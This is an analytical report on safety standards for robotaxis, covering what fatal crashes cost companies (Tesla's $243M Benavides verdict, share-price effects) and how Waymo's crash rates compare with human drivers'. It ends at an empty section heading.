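RAND's model counts deaths. Most arguments for a stricter standard are about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

**One fault can affect the whole fleet.** Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so their crash rate changes slowly and last year's rate is a good guide to this year's. A self-driving fleet's crash rate comes from driving with software that the company may be about to replace. An update could put the same dangerous fault into every car overnight, and no one could predict it from the fleet's past crash rate. A fault that caused one serious crash every 10 million miles might go unnoticed in a small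 fleet. In a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis driving 250 million miles every three months, it would cause about 25 serious crashes in that time.

A company can also correct every car at once, as Cruise did with its software recall, which nobody can do with human drivers. Crashes from known faults are already in the fleet's crash rate, so demanding a lower rate because of them would count them twice. The remaining danger comes from faults that have not yet caused a crash. Companies can limit it by trying each update on a few cars first and by being able to stop the fleet quickly. Some faults will get through anyway, so wanting a margin of safety is sensible, but that doesn't settle whether the cars should be twice as safe or five times as safe.

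**Pedestrians did not agree to the risk.** Passengers choose to get into a robotaxi and get a ride in return, but pedestrians face the risk without choosing it or getting a ride. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, compares new technologies with medical experiments, which require informed consent because they expose people to unknown hazards. On this view, the public is taking part in an experiment without having been asked.

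But pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, and no city could get the consent of everyone who crosses a street. If an automated car replaces a more dangerous human driver, pedestrians are better off. This reply works only if the cars are safer for pedestrians in particular. A fleet could have a better overall record because it protects its passengers well, yet hit more people on foot. It could also add so much traffic that pedestrians face more danger despite a lower crash rate per mile. The objection therefore supports a separate standard for people outside the car, set by someone who represents them. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers who decides what is safe enough, and on what data, to be the most important ethical issue.

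**No driver can be punished for the harm.** A human driver who kills someone through recklessness can lose their licence or go to prison, which deters other drivers and may give the victim's family some sense of justice. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the car's operator, and a driverless car would not have had one. Someone who doubts that companies will face serious consequences for deaths has reason to demand that the cars be safer before they are allowed on the road.

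Companies can still pay damages and lose their permits, and they can usually compensate victims better than an individual can. Cruise's suspension cost it far more than any driver could have paid. A lower crash rate wouldn't make anyone more accountable for the remaining crashes, so stronger liability and criminal law would address the worry about accountability more directly. That worry is reasonable, though, since none of Cruise's fines was for the woman's injuries.

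Average crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. A sober, careful driver could therefore be less safe after switching to a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than this average.

In an invented example, drunk drivers account for 5% of miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. If the sober crash rate is 1, the average is:

(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45

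An automated car that is 10% safer than average crashes about 30% more often than a sober driver. To match the sober driver, it would have to be 31% safer than average.

The reply is that drunk drivers are part of real traffic, so the average is the right comparison for a fleet that replaces a typical mix of drivers. But robotaxis may not replace a typical mix. In the example, the car that is 10% safer than average would prevent many crashes if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but cause extra ones if they would otherwise have ridden with sober taxi drivers. This is a strong reason to set the standard above the average driver. On these invented numbers, though, a car would match a sober driver if it were about 1.5 times as safe as average, well below the four to five times that people in China and South Korea seemed to require.

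## What a death costs the company and its rivals

A robotaxi company can estimate how much fatal crashes will cost it each year:

expected yearly loss = expected fatal crashes per year × average loss per crash

The loss from a crash includes legal damages, suspended operations, delayed expansion, lost customers and dearer capital. Insurance mainly covers the first.

| Part of the loss | Example | Can the company insure it? |
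|---|---|---|
| Legal damages | Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family | Usually for compensation and legal costs, often not for fines or punitive damages |
| Suspended operations | Cruise's lost permits | Rarely, since cover for interrupted business usually requires physical damage |
| Delayed expansion | A city or state postponing approval | Hardly ever |
| Lost customers | Passengers switching to a rival | Only to a small extent |
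| Dearer capital | Investors wanting a higher return | No |

Even the insured part can come back to the company, because insurers may raise its premiums after a large claim.

### How many fatal crashes to expect

In March 2026, Waymo (2026) put its mileage at over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles on city streets, so at the human rate a fleet of that size would have:

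208 × 0.022 ≈ 4.6 fatal crashes a year

If the cars were in 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, the figure would be about 0.9 a year. The 80% is assumed, not measured. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. Its calculations assume that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate.

| Reduction compared with human drivers | Fatal crashes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
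|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 99% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 37% |

With an 80% reduction, the fleet would have about a 6% chance of going three years without a fatal crash. Waymo also plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027. A growing company should therefore expect a death even if its cars are much safer than human drivers.

Most of these crashes might not be the car's fault. By Teoh and colleagues' count, Waymo's cars were the main contributor in at most 10 of 64 police-reportable crashes. Nobody has shown that the share is the same for fatal crashes, but if it is, a fleet with 0.9 fatal crashes a year would cause at most about one every seven years.

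The expected loss then depends heavily on whether the public, regulators and courts distinguish between causing a crash and being in one. If a fatal crash costs the company $1 billion when its car is at fault and $10 million when it isn't, the expected loss is about $150 million a year, nearly all of it from crashes the company's cars cause. If every fatal crash costs $1 billion, the expected loss is over $900 million a year.

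### Dearer capital

A company can pay more for capital before it has had any fatal crash, because investors may want a higher return for the risk of one. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, set out a model of this for companies that adopt AI:

company value = (normal yearly cash flow − chance of an incident × loss) ÷ (ordinary required return + tail-risk premium)

The tail-risk premium is the extra return investors require for accepting a small chance of a very large loss. The risk of a fatal crash therefore lowers the company's value both by reducing its expected cash flow and by raising the return investors require.

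In an invented example, a company earns $1 billion a year and investors want a 10% return, so it is worth $10 billion. A 5% chance each year of losing $1 billion lowers its expected annual cash flow to $950 million and its value to $9.5 billion. If investors also want a 10.5% return, this higher cost of capital lowers the value by nearly as much again, to about $9.05 billion.

In the model, the premium rises with the chance of an incident multiplied by the square of the loss. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, $10 million, but the first adds ten times as much to the premium. A company that a single crash could shut down would therefore pay more for capital than one facing frequent small claims.

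Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model using share prices from the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over two weeks, shares in companies with poor ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks did about four percentage points worse than shares in companies with good ratings. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI. Option prices showed that investors were more concerned about sharp falls in the poorly rated companies' shares, but analysts' earnings forecasts for the two groups did not diverge, so the gap seems to have come from a change in the return investors required.

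This evidence applies only indirectly to robotaxis, because Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies and the release of a chatbot is very different from a death on the road. Also, in standard finance theory, investors can spread company-specific risks across many shares, so they shouldn't need extra return for bearing them.

### Share prices after crashes of automated cars

Economists use event studies to measure what an event costs a listed company. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the event, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return.

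Nobody seems to have published an event study limited to crashes of automated cars. The closest, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The two best-known crashes are poorly suited to such a study. Uber was still privately owned in 2018, so it had no public share price, and GM reported quarterly earnings on the day California suspended Cruise's permits, so the effects of the two events on its shares are hard to separate.

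The figures that exist are mostly raw price changes reported by the press:

| Event | Share | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash, March 2018 | Nvidia | About ten days | −12% |
| Federal investigation of a fatal Tesla crash, March 2018 | Tesla | Part of one day | −8.3% |
| Nvidia suspends self-driving tests, March 2018 | Nvidia | Part of the same day | −9% |
| $243 million Autopilot verdict, August 2025 | Tesla | One day | −1.8% |

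The Nvidia figure for the whole period comes from Electronic Design. The one-day falls in 2018 come from the Reuters article *U.S. opens probe into fatal Tesla crash, fire in California*, and the last row comes from the Barron's article *More Self-Driving Controversy Isn't Bad For Tesla. It's Bad For Everyone*.

The falls in share prices in 2018 are weak evidence of what a death costs a company, even though they look large. Tesla's shares fell after news of the investigation and on the same day that Nvidia suspended its tests, including those with Tesla, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Technology shares in general were also falling that month.

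The 2025 figure is easier to interpret because Barron's also reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.6% that day. Tesla fell only 0.2 percentage points more, a difference too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's fluctuation.

The first Autopilot death had little effect on Tesla's shares. According to Fortune's *Tesla Shares Aren’t Slipping as Bad as Expected After Autopilot Fatality* (2016), early losses were smaller than expected. A few days later, Fortune (2016) reported that the stock had not fallen on the news. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, said this did not prove the death was unimportant to investors.

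Bad publicity can do more lasting damage. *Do negative events really have deteriorating effects on stock performance?* (Lim and Tan, 2022) found a prolonged negative effect on Tesla's shares after a customer protest at the 2021 Shanghai motor show, even though Tesla responded immediately. The protest did not involve an automated crash.

### Fault and involvement in air crashes

Airlines have a longer record, with many fatal crashes involving listed companies. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines lost a modest amount of value after fatal crashes. In a bachelor's thesis, which is weaker evidence, Havelaar (2018) found an abnormal return of −3.2% for the airline from the crash until two days afterwards, and no reaction for competing airlines or manufacturers (*The Effect of Aviation Disasters on the Stock Market*).

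Fault matters more for manufacturers, whose aircraft may or may not have contributed to a crash. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares lost just under 0.5% after a typical crash, but that the reaction varied greatly with whether the manufacturer was potentially at fault. The average loss across all crashes can therefore be much smaller than the loss for a manufacturer that may be to blame.

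The most severe case is the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago on May 25, 1979, which killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, lost about 10% of its market value, or $100 million, in the first four days, and a further 10% when the US aviation regulator grounded all DC-10s. Its shares recovered some of the loss when evidence emerged that improper maintenance was the likely cause. The size of the net loss is disputed. Chalk (1986) estimated it at 14% to 22%, while Karels (1989) found anything from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, depending on the dates used, and none of his estimates was statistically significant.

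Karels also found that American's shares fell by about 2% after the crash, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the regulator grounded the DC-10, American lost 5.3% and other airlines that flew it lost 2.9%, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. The grounding seems to have hurt the airlines that flew the DC-10 more than the crash did.

Passengers returned quickly after another DC-10 crash, in Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. Compared with before the crash, about a third of passengers who booked in the first two weeks on the 14 routes studied avoided the aircraft. By eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. If robotaxi passengers behave the same way, a company may lose less from customers leaving than from a suspension.

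A company often gets bad publicity before anyone knows who was at fault. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told the authorities that driver assistance was on, and the claim made the headline of *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using 'Autopilot' Feature* (Gil, 2026). Federal investigators later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

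### Whether rivals lose or gain

A crash can also harm companies that had nothing to do with it. Firms in an industry have a collective reputation when people judge each one partly by what the others have done. The economist Jean Tirole modeled this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996).

In Tirole's model, customers see only part of a firm's past behaviour, so they also judge it by its group's record. Each firm has less reason to behave well, because it shares credit and blame with the rest of the group. If the group already has a bad reputation, a firm gains even less by behaving well. Firms then behave badly and the reputation stays bad, so newcomers can suffer for a scandal from before they arrived.

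Suppose a safety programme costs a robotaxi company $20 million, and being recognised as safer is worth $100 million. The programme is worth the money only if there is at least a 20% chance that the public will notice the difference. If people treat all self-driving cars as the same, the company has less financial reason to fund the programme.

Rivals can gain when customers leave the company that crashed. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that airlines whose routes overlapped more with the crashed airline's did better, which suggests that passengers switched to them. It also found a negative effect on airlines in general.

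The Tempe crash seems to have hurt Nvidia by damaging the whole industry's reputation. Nvidia suspended its tests and its shares fell, even though its chief executive said that Uber did not use Nvidia's self-driving system. Public fear of self-driving cars in general, not just Uber's, also rose that spring.

Waymo tried to separate itself from Uber. *Death by Uber* (Scali and Swenson, 2018) reported that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told car dealers he was confident its technology would have avoided the crash. Roland Rust, a marketing professor, agreed that it probably would have, and thought carmakers would be foolish to partner with Uber (Smith Brain Trust, 2018, published by the University of Maryland's business school). Arizona's governor suspended only Uber's testing, and Waymo opened its public robotaxi service there two years later. Waymo had no share price separate from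 Alphabet's, so we can't tell whether investors thought it had gained.

California suspended Cruise in October 2023 but not Waymo, whose driverless mileage more than quadrupled the following year. In Los Angeles alone, Waymo's mileage rose from 0.14 million miles in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024, according to the company's figures in Teoh and colleagues' study. Cruise's failure removed a competitor in San Francisco, but Waymo's growth doesn't measure what it gained from the suspension, because much of that growth came in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Cruise had little or no driverless service to lose.

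According to OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025), Chinese authorities slowed approvals of self-driving cars after a fatal crash in which driver assistance was on. The slowdown seems to have harmed companies other than the one whose car crashed.

These cases are too few to show whether rivals usually lose or gain, but in each one regulators determined much of the outcome. Arizona and California each suspended one company, which left its rivals free to expand, whereas China's slowdown affected the whole industry.

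### The Benavides verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about driver assistance, provides the clearest public figure for what a death can cost in court. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, Insurance Journal reported.

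In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Compensatory damages pay for the victims' losses. Punitive damages, which made up 82% of the total here, are meant to punish a defendant for especially bad conduct and deter others. They are also the part a company is least likely to be able to insure, because Florida and several other states restrict insurance against punishment for one's own misconduct.

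Tesla's marketing was part of the case against it. The victims' lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The award is therefore a poor guide to what a crash would cost a company that describes its system accurately.

Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation may also understate what a robotaxi company would owe. The jury held others, mainly the driver, responsible for two-thirds of the harm, but a driverless car has no driver to share the blame. If Tesla's share is 33% of the compensation, the full amount is about $129 million.

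Tesla could have paid much less if it had accepted a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), which also reported that dozens of similar cases were pending. Settlements are often confidential, as Uber's was, so public verdicts are not a representative sample of what companies pay.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

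Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal organisation. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* opposes making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry, and calls the punitive award excessive. An association of property and casualty insurers joined the Chamber's brief, which is unsurprising because insurers pay many product liability awards.

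The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. If it doesn't, they want the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

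Either total is small for Tesla, which was worth nearly $1 trillion at the time of the verdict. The $243 million was about 0.02% of its value. The same amount would be almost a quarter of the value of a $1 billion start-up.

### What these costs reward

The expected loss gives companies a reason to prevent crashes, and punitive damages add a reason not to exaggerate what their cars can do. The incentive to prevent crashes is strongest when the cost depends on fault. If a company loses as much when another driver knocks a pedestrian into its car as when its own software fails, it has less reason to fix the software and more reason to avoid busy streets.

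Companies can also reduce their expected loss by driving less. The fleet that covers 208 million miles a year with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would be in about 0.5 fewer fatal crashes a year if it halved its mileage. But if people drove the other 104 million miles themselves, they would have about 2.3. Total fatal crashes would rise by nearly two a year, yet the company's expected loss would fall, because it pays for the crashes its cars have and earns nothing for those they prevent.

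Slower growth is still sensible while a company is unsure how safe its software is. The incentive to grow slowly becomes harmful when the company has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers but holds them back because one death could end the programme.

Larger penalties do not always make a financially weak company more careful. A start-up that would go bankrupt after any serious crash has no more to lose from a $1 billion judgment than from a $200 million one. Financial pressure may also lead companies to spend less on safety. Among American airlines, lower profits have tended to precede higher accident rates, especially at small and mid-sized carriers.

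These costs can also give a company a reason to hide a crash, if it expects to lose more by disclosing it. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, sold more than $2 billion of shares in 2016, eleven days after the first Autopilot death, without having told the public about it. Tesla had told NHTSA, but the public learned of the death only when the regulator announced it on June 30, nearly eight weeks after the crash. Coffee thought Tesla should have disclosed it earlier. Tesla's share price barely moved after the news, so the company may have had little to gain from keeping quiet.

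A company that hides safety risks can also face the cost of a shareholder lawsuit. In August 2025, shareholders sued Tesla and Musk, alleging that the company had hidden safety risks in its robotaxis, according to the OECD's *Tesla and Elon Musk Sued Over Robotaxi AI Safety Risks and Securities* (2025). Because such claims are about what investors were told, a company could face one even if nobody had died.

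Three days after the Tempe crash, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote that Uber needed to be "unflinchingly candid" with investigators (Smith (2018), in *Uber’s fatal crash*). Uber largely was and resumed testing, while Cruise was less open and lost its permits. Two cases can't establish that candour helps a company. Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, far too little to discourage a company from hiding a crash that could cost it hundreds of millions. The threat of losing its permits is a much stronger deterrent, provided that regulators are more lenient with companies that report their mistakes than with those that hide them.

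## How the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers are compared

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Comparing a company's rate fairly with human drivers' requires several adjustments, because companies have to report minor scrapes that most people never mention to the police, and robotaxis drive in different places from most people.

The comparison also depends on which crashes one counts. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo now reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers have, which makes its cars about 19 times as safe by that measure. For crashes with any injury, it reports 82% fewer, or between five and six times as safe.

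### Which crashes count

Data on automated cars' crashes come from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA designed mainly to reveal defects. Many of the reported crashes are trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

Since NHTSA amended the order on June 16, 2025, a company generally has to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves no other vehicle, or involves the automated car hitting something. Waymo (2025) points out that this rule treats crashes differently depending on which car hits the other. For example, a company must report a crash if its robotaxi bumps into another car and does $300 of damage, but not if another car bumps into the robotaxi and does the same damage. Automated cars may therefore seem to be at fault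 more often in reports after that date, even if they drive no differently.

Waymo avoids most of these problems by comparing more serious crashes:

| Outcome | How Waymo counts its own crashes | How it counts human drivers' crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Federal reports | Police reports, plus an estimate of unreported crashes |
| Airbag deployment | Federal reports and video | Police reports |
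| Serious injury or death | Police reports on crashes in the federal data | Police reports |

Whether a vehicle was towed would be a poor measure of crash severity, because companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't go on driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

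Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out untouched vehicles.

The serious-injury count is so small that a few late police reports could noticeably change it. Waymo has to request each report, and it labels a crash "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

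### Vehicles and crashes

Police statistics usually give the number of crashes, but a company knows how many of its own vehicles crashed. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing the two rates makes the company look worse than it is.

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with the 0.5 figure.

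American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo and the IIHS researchers count crashed vehicles, not crashes.

### Matching the streets

Human drivers' crash rates vary a lot between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It therefore uses police and mileage records from the counties where it operates to calculate the human crash rates it compares its cars with.

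Waymo leaves freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, out of the comparison. Crashes are much rarer per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including freeway driving only for humans would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses.

Robotaxis also spend more time than most cars in busy districts, where crashes are more common. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there. For example, people in a city might crash twice per million miles in quiet districts and six times in busy ones. If they drive the same number of miles in each, their average is 4 crashes per million miles. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy districts, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 5.

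When Waymo introduced this adjustment in October 2024, it raised the human crash rates by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash. The largest increase, 29%, was for injury crashes. If the adjustment still raises that rate by 29%, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 77% without it.

The adjustment is sensible, but it can't account for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If robotaxis drive more at night than other cars do, the comparison is somewhat biased against them.

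### Crashes people do not report

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. If 32% are unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the number in police records (1 ÷ 0.68).

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The correction uses a national estimate of underreporting, but drivers in some cities may report more of their crashes than drivers in others.

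Waymo doesn't adjust the humanrates of airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes for underreporting. People probably fail to report some of those crashes too, so these comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's figure through June 2026

Over its 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. Those two numbers give the rest:

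55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58 crashes expected

58 − 55 = 3 crashes observed

Waymo's percentages for each city also show where the three crashes happened.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes, rounded | Observed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
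| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |

More than half of the expected crashes are in San Francisco, so the result depends heavily on the human crash rate there. If that rate were half as high, Waymo would have about 93% fewer serious crashes than expected. With the original rate, if late police reports doubled the number of observed crashes from three to six, the reduction would be about 90%.

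Chance could easily have made the number of serious crashes one or seven instead of three. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the number of crashes observed. If we treat the human rate as exact, the interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Serious crashes include fatal ones, which Waymo doesn't report separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

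The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the one in front, but it does less to keep the car from being hit from behind.

### The IIHS study

The July 2026 IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is an important check on Waymo's figures, because Waymo calculates them itself. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from Waymo's total and left the human total as the police recorded it.

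Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, assuming the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and generally no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each crash, and they settled the rest by discussion. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which made Waymo look worse.

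| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which means its cars crashed 60% to 75% less often. They were also in 81% fewer injury crashes.

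Waymo had driven too few miles in Austin for the result to show much about its safety there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over the 555,000 miles it had driven, and Waymo had two. With so few crashes, Waymo's true crash rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

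The cyclist result is similarly uncertain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which put its rate at 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Companies also had to report even the slightest contact with a cyclist, which a human driver might not report. Through June 2026, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 it expected.

The two methods differ most in San Francisco. Before correcting for unreported crashes, Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at about 4.6 per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two methods give nearly identical rates.

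Geography is part of the explanation, because Teoh and colleagues used data for the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. According to Waymo, California's police records also miss many crashes that only damage property. This fits the IIHS data, in which 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The 35% reduction in San Francisco is therefore probably an underestimate.

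A weakness of the IIHS method is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify similar descriptions and checked its answers against other fields in the federal reports. In 46% of crashes where those fields named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to them. The model's classifications also tended to reflect the company's point of view. The damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the one that did so in only seven of them.

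Human readers may be harder to mislead, and Teoh and colleagues used the airbag data directly. But they judged which car mainly caused a crash from the same kind of description, so those judgments deserve some caution.

### Insurance claims

Researchers can check crash-rate comparisons against insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports or crash descriptions. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers. People make these claims when they think the other party owes them money, so the claims reflect fault better than a count of all crashes does.

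Over Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, the researchers found 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers would have had, and no injury claims at all. A later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises its results, under the full title *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026):

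| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Recent human-driven cars with driver assistance | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo's own figures and the IIHS study both compare new robotaxis with human-driven cars of every age, which can be criticized because newer cars have better safety equipment. Based on the second row, that equipment seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage.

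Waymo employees helped write the claims study, so it is not fully independent. Counting claims also misses people who are hurt but never file one.

### Slower streets

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* suggests that this could make Waymo's crash rate look lower than it is.

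Fast roads can't explain most of the difference. About 20% of the human drivers' crashes happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, or 26% if we leave out crashes where the limit was unknown. If we remove all of those crashes from the human total but keep the miles people drove on those roads, which unfairly favors human drivers, their rate falls from 4.06 to between 3.0 and 3.3 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still about 60% lower.

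The objection is stronger for severe crashes, which depend more on speed. Waymo's adjustment for district helps, but a district can contain both fast and slow streets. A better comparison would use mileage for each speed limit, but Teoh and colleagues did not have that data.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but about half of the Waymos involved in crashes in the IIHS study were empty. Only property damage resulted from 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymos, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones.

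Jang estimated the size of this effect using crashes from every company. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

But Jang's figure measures how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash, so it doesn't mean that Waymo's safety advantage shrinks by 42%. If the empty Waymos in the IIHS study had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

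Crashes with an airbag deployment are another way to check whether empty seats explain Waymo's lower injury rate, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo reports an 82% reduction both in these crashes and in crashes with an injury, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of its results.

Empty miles also add traffic. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it replaces, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a 64% reduction per mile replaced. Injury crashes would increase only if it drove more than five miles for each mile it replaced. These figures exclude crashes between other cars caused by the extra congestion.

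### Mileage supplied by the company

Waymo supplies the mileage for both its own figures and the IIHS study. If it had overstated that mileage, its crash rates would be too low in both. Teoh and Kidd are also not complete outsiders, since they and Waymo researchers helped write a checklist of good practice for such studies.

Waymo would have had to exaggerate its mileage greatly to account for the results. At the human crash rate, 64 crashes would occur in about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have had to report three times its true mileage. For its latest serious-injury figure, it would have had to report about 19 times its true mileage. Operators also report driverless miles to California's regulators, which makes a large exaggeration riskier.

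Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage, and outsiders have used them to find problems. In 2024, comments from Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse led to some of the changes Waymo made to its data that October. In that update, Waymo reclassified four crashes as injury crashes because someone had reported an injury of unknown severity.

Federal rules would be better than relying on companies to publish their data voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios.

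### Companies other than Waymo

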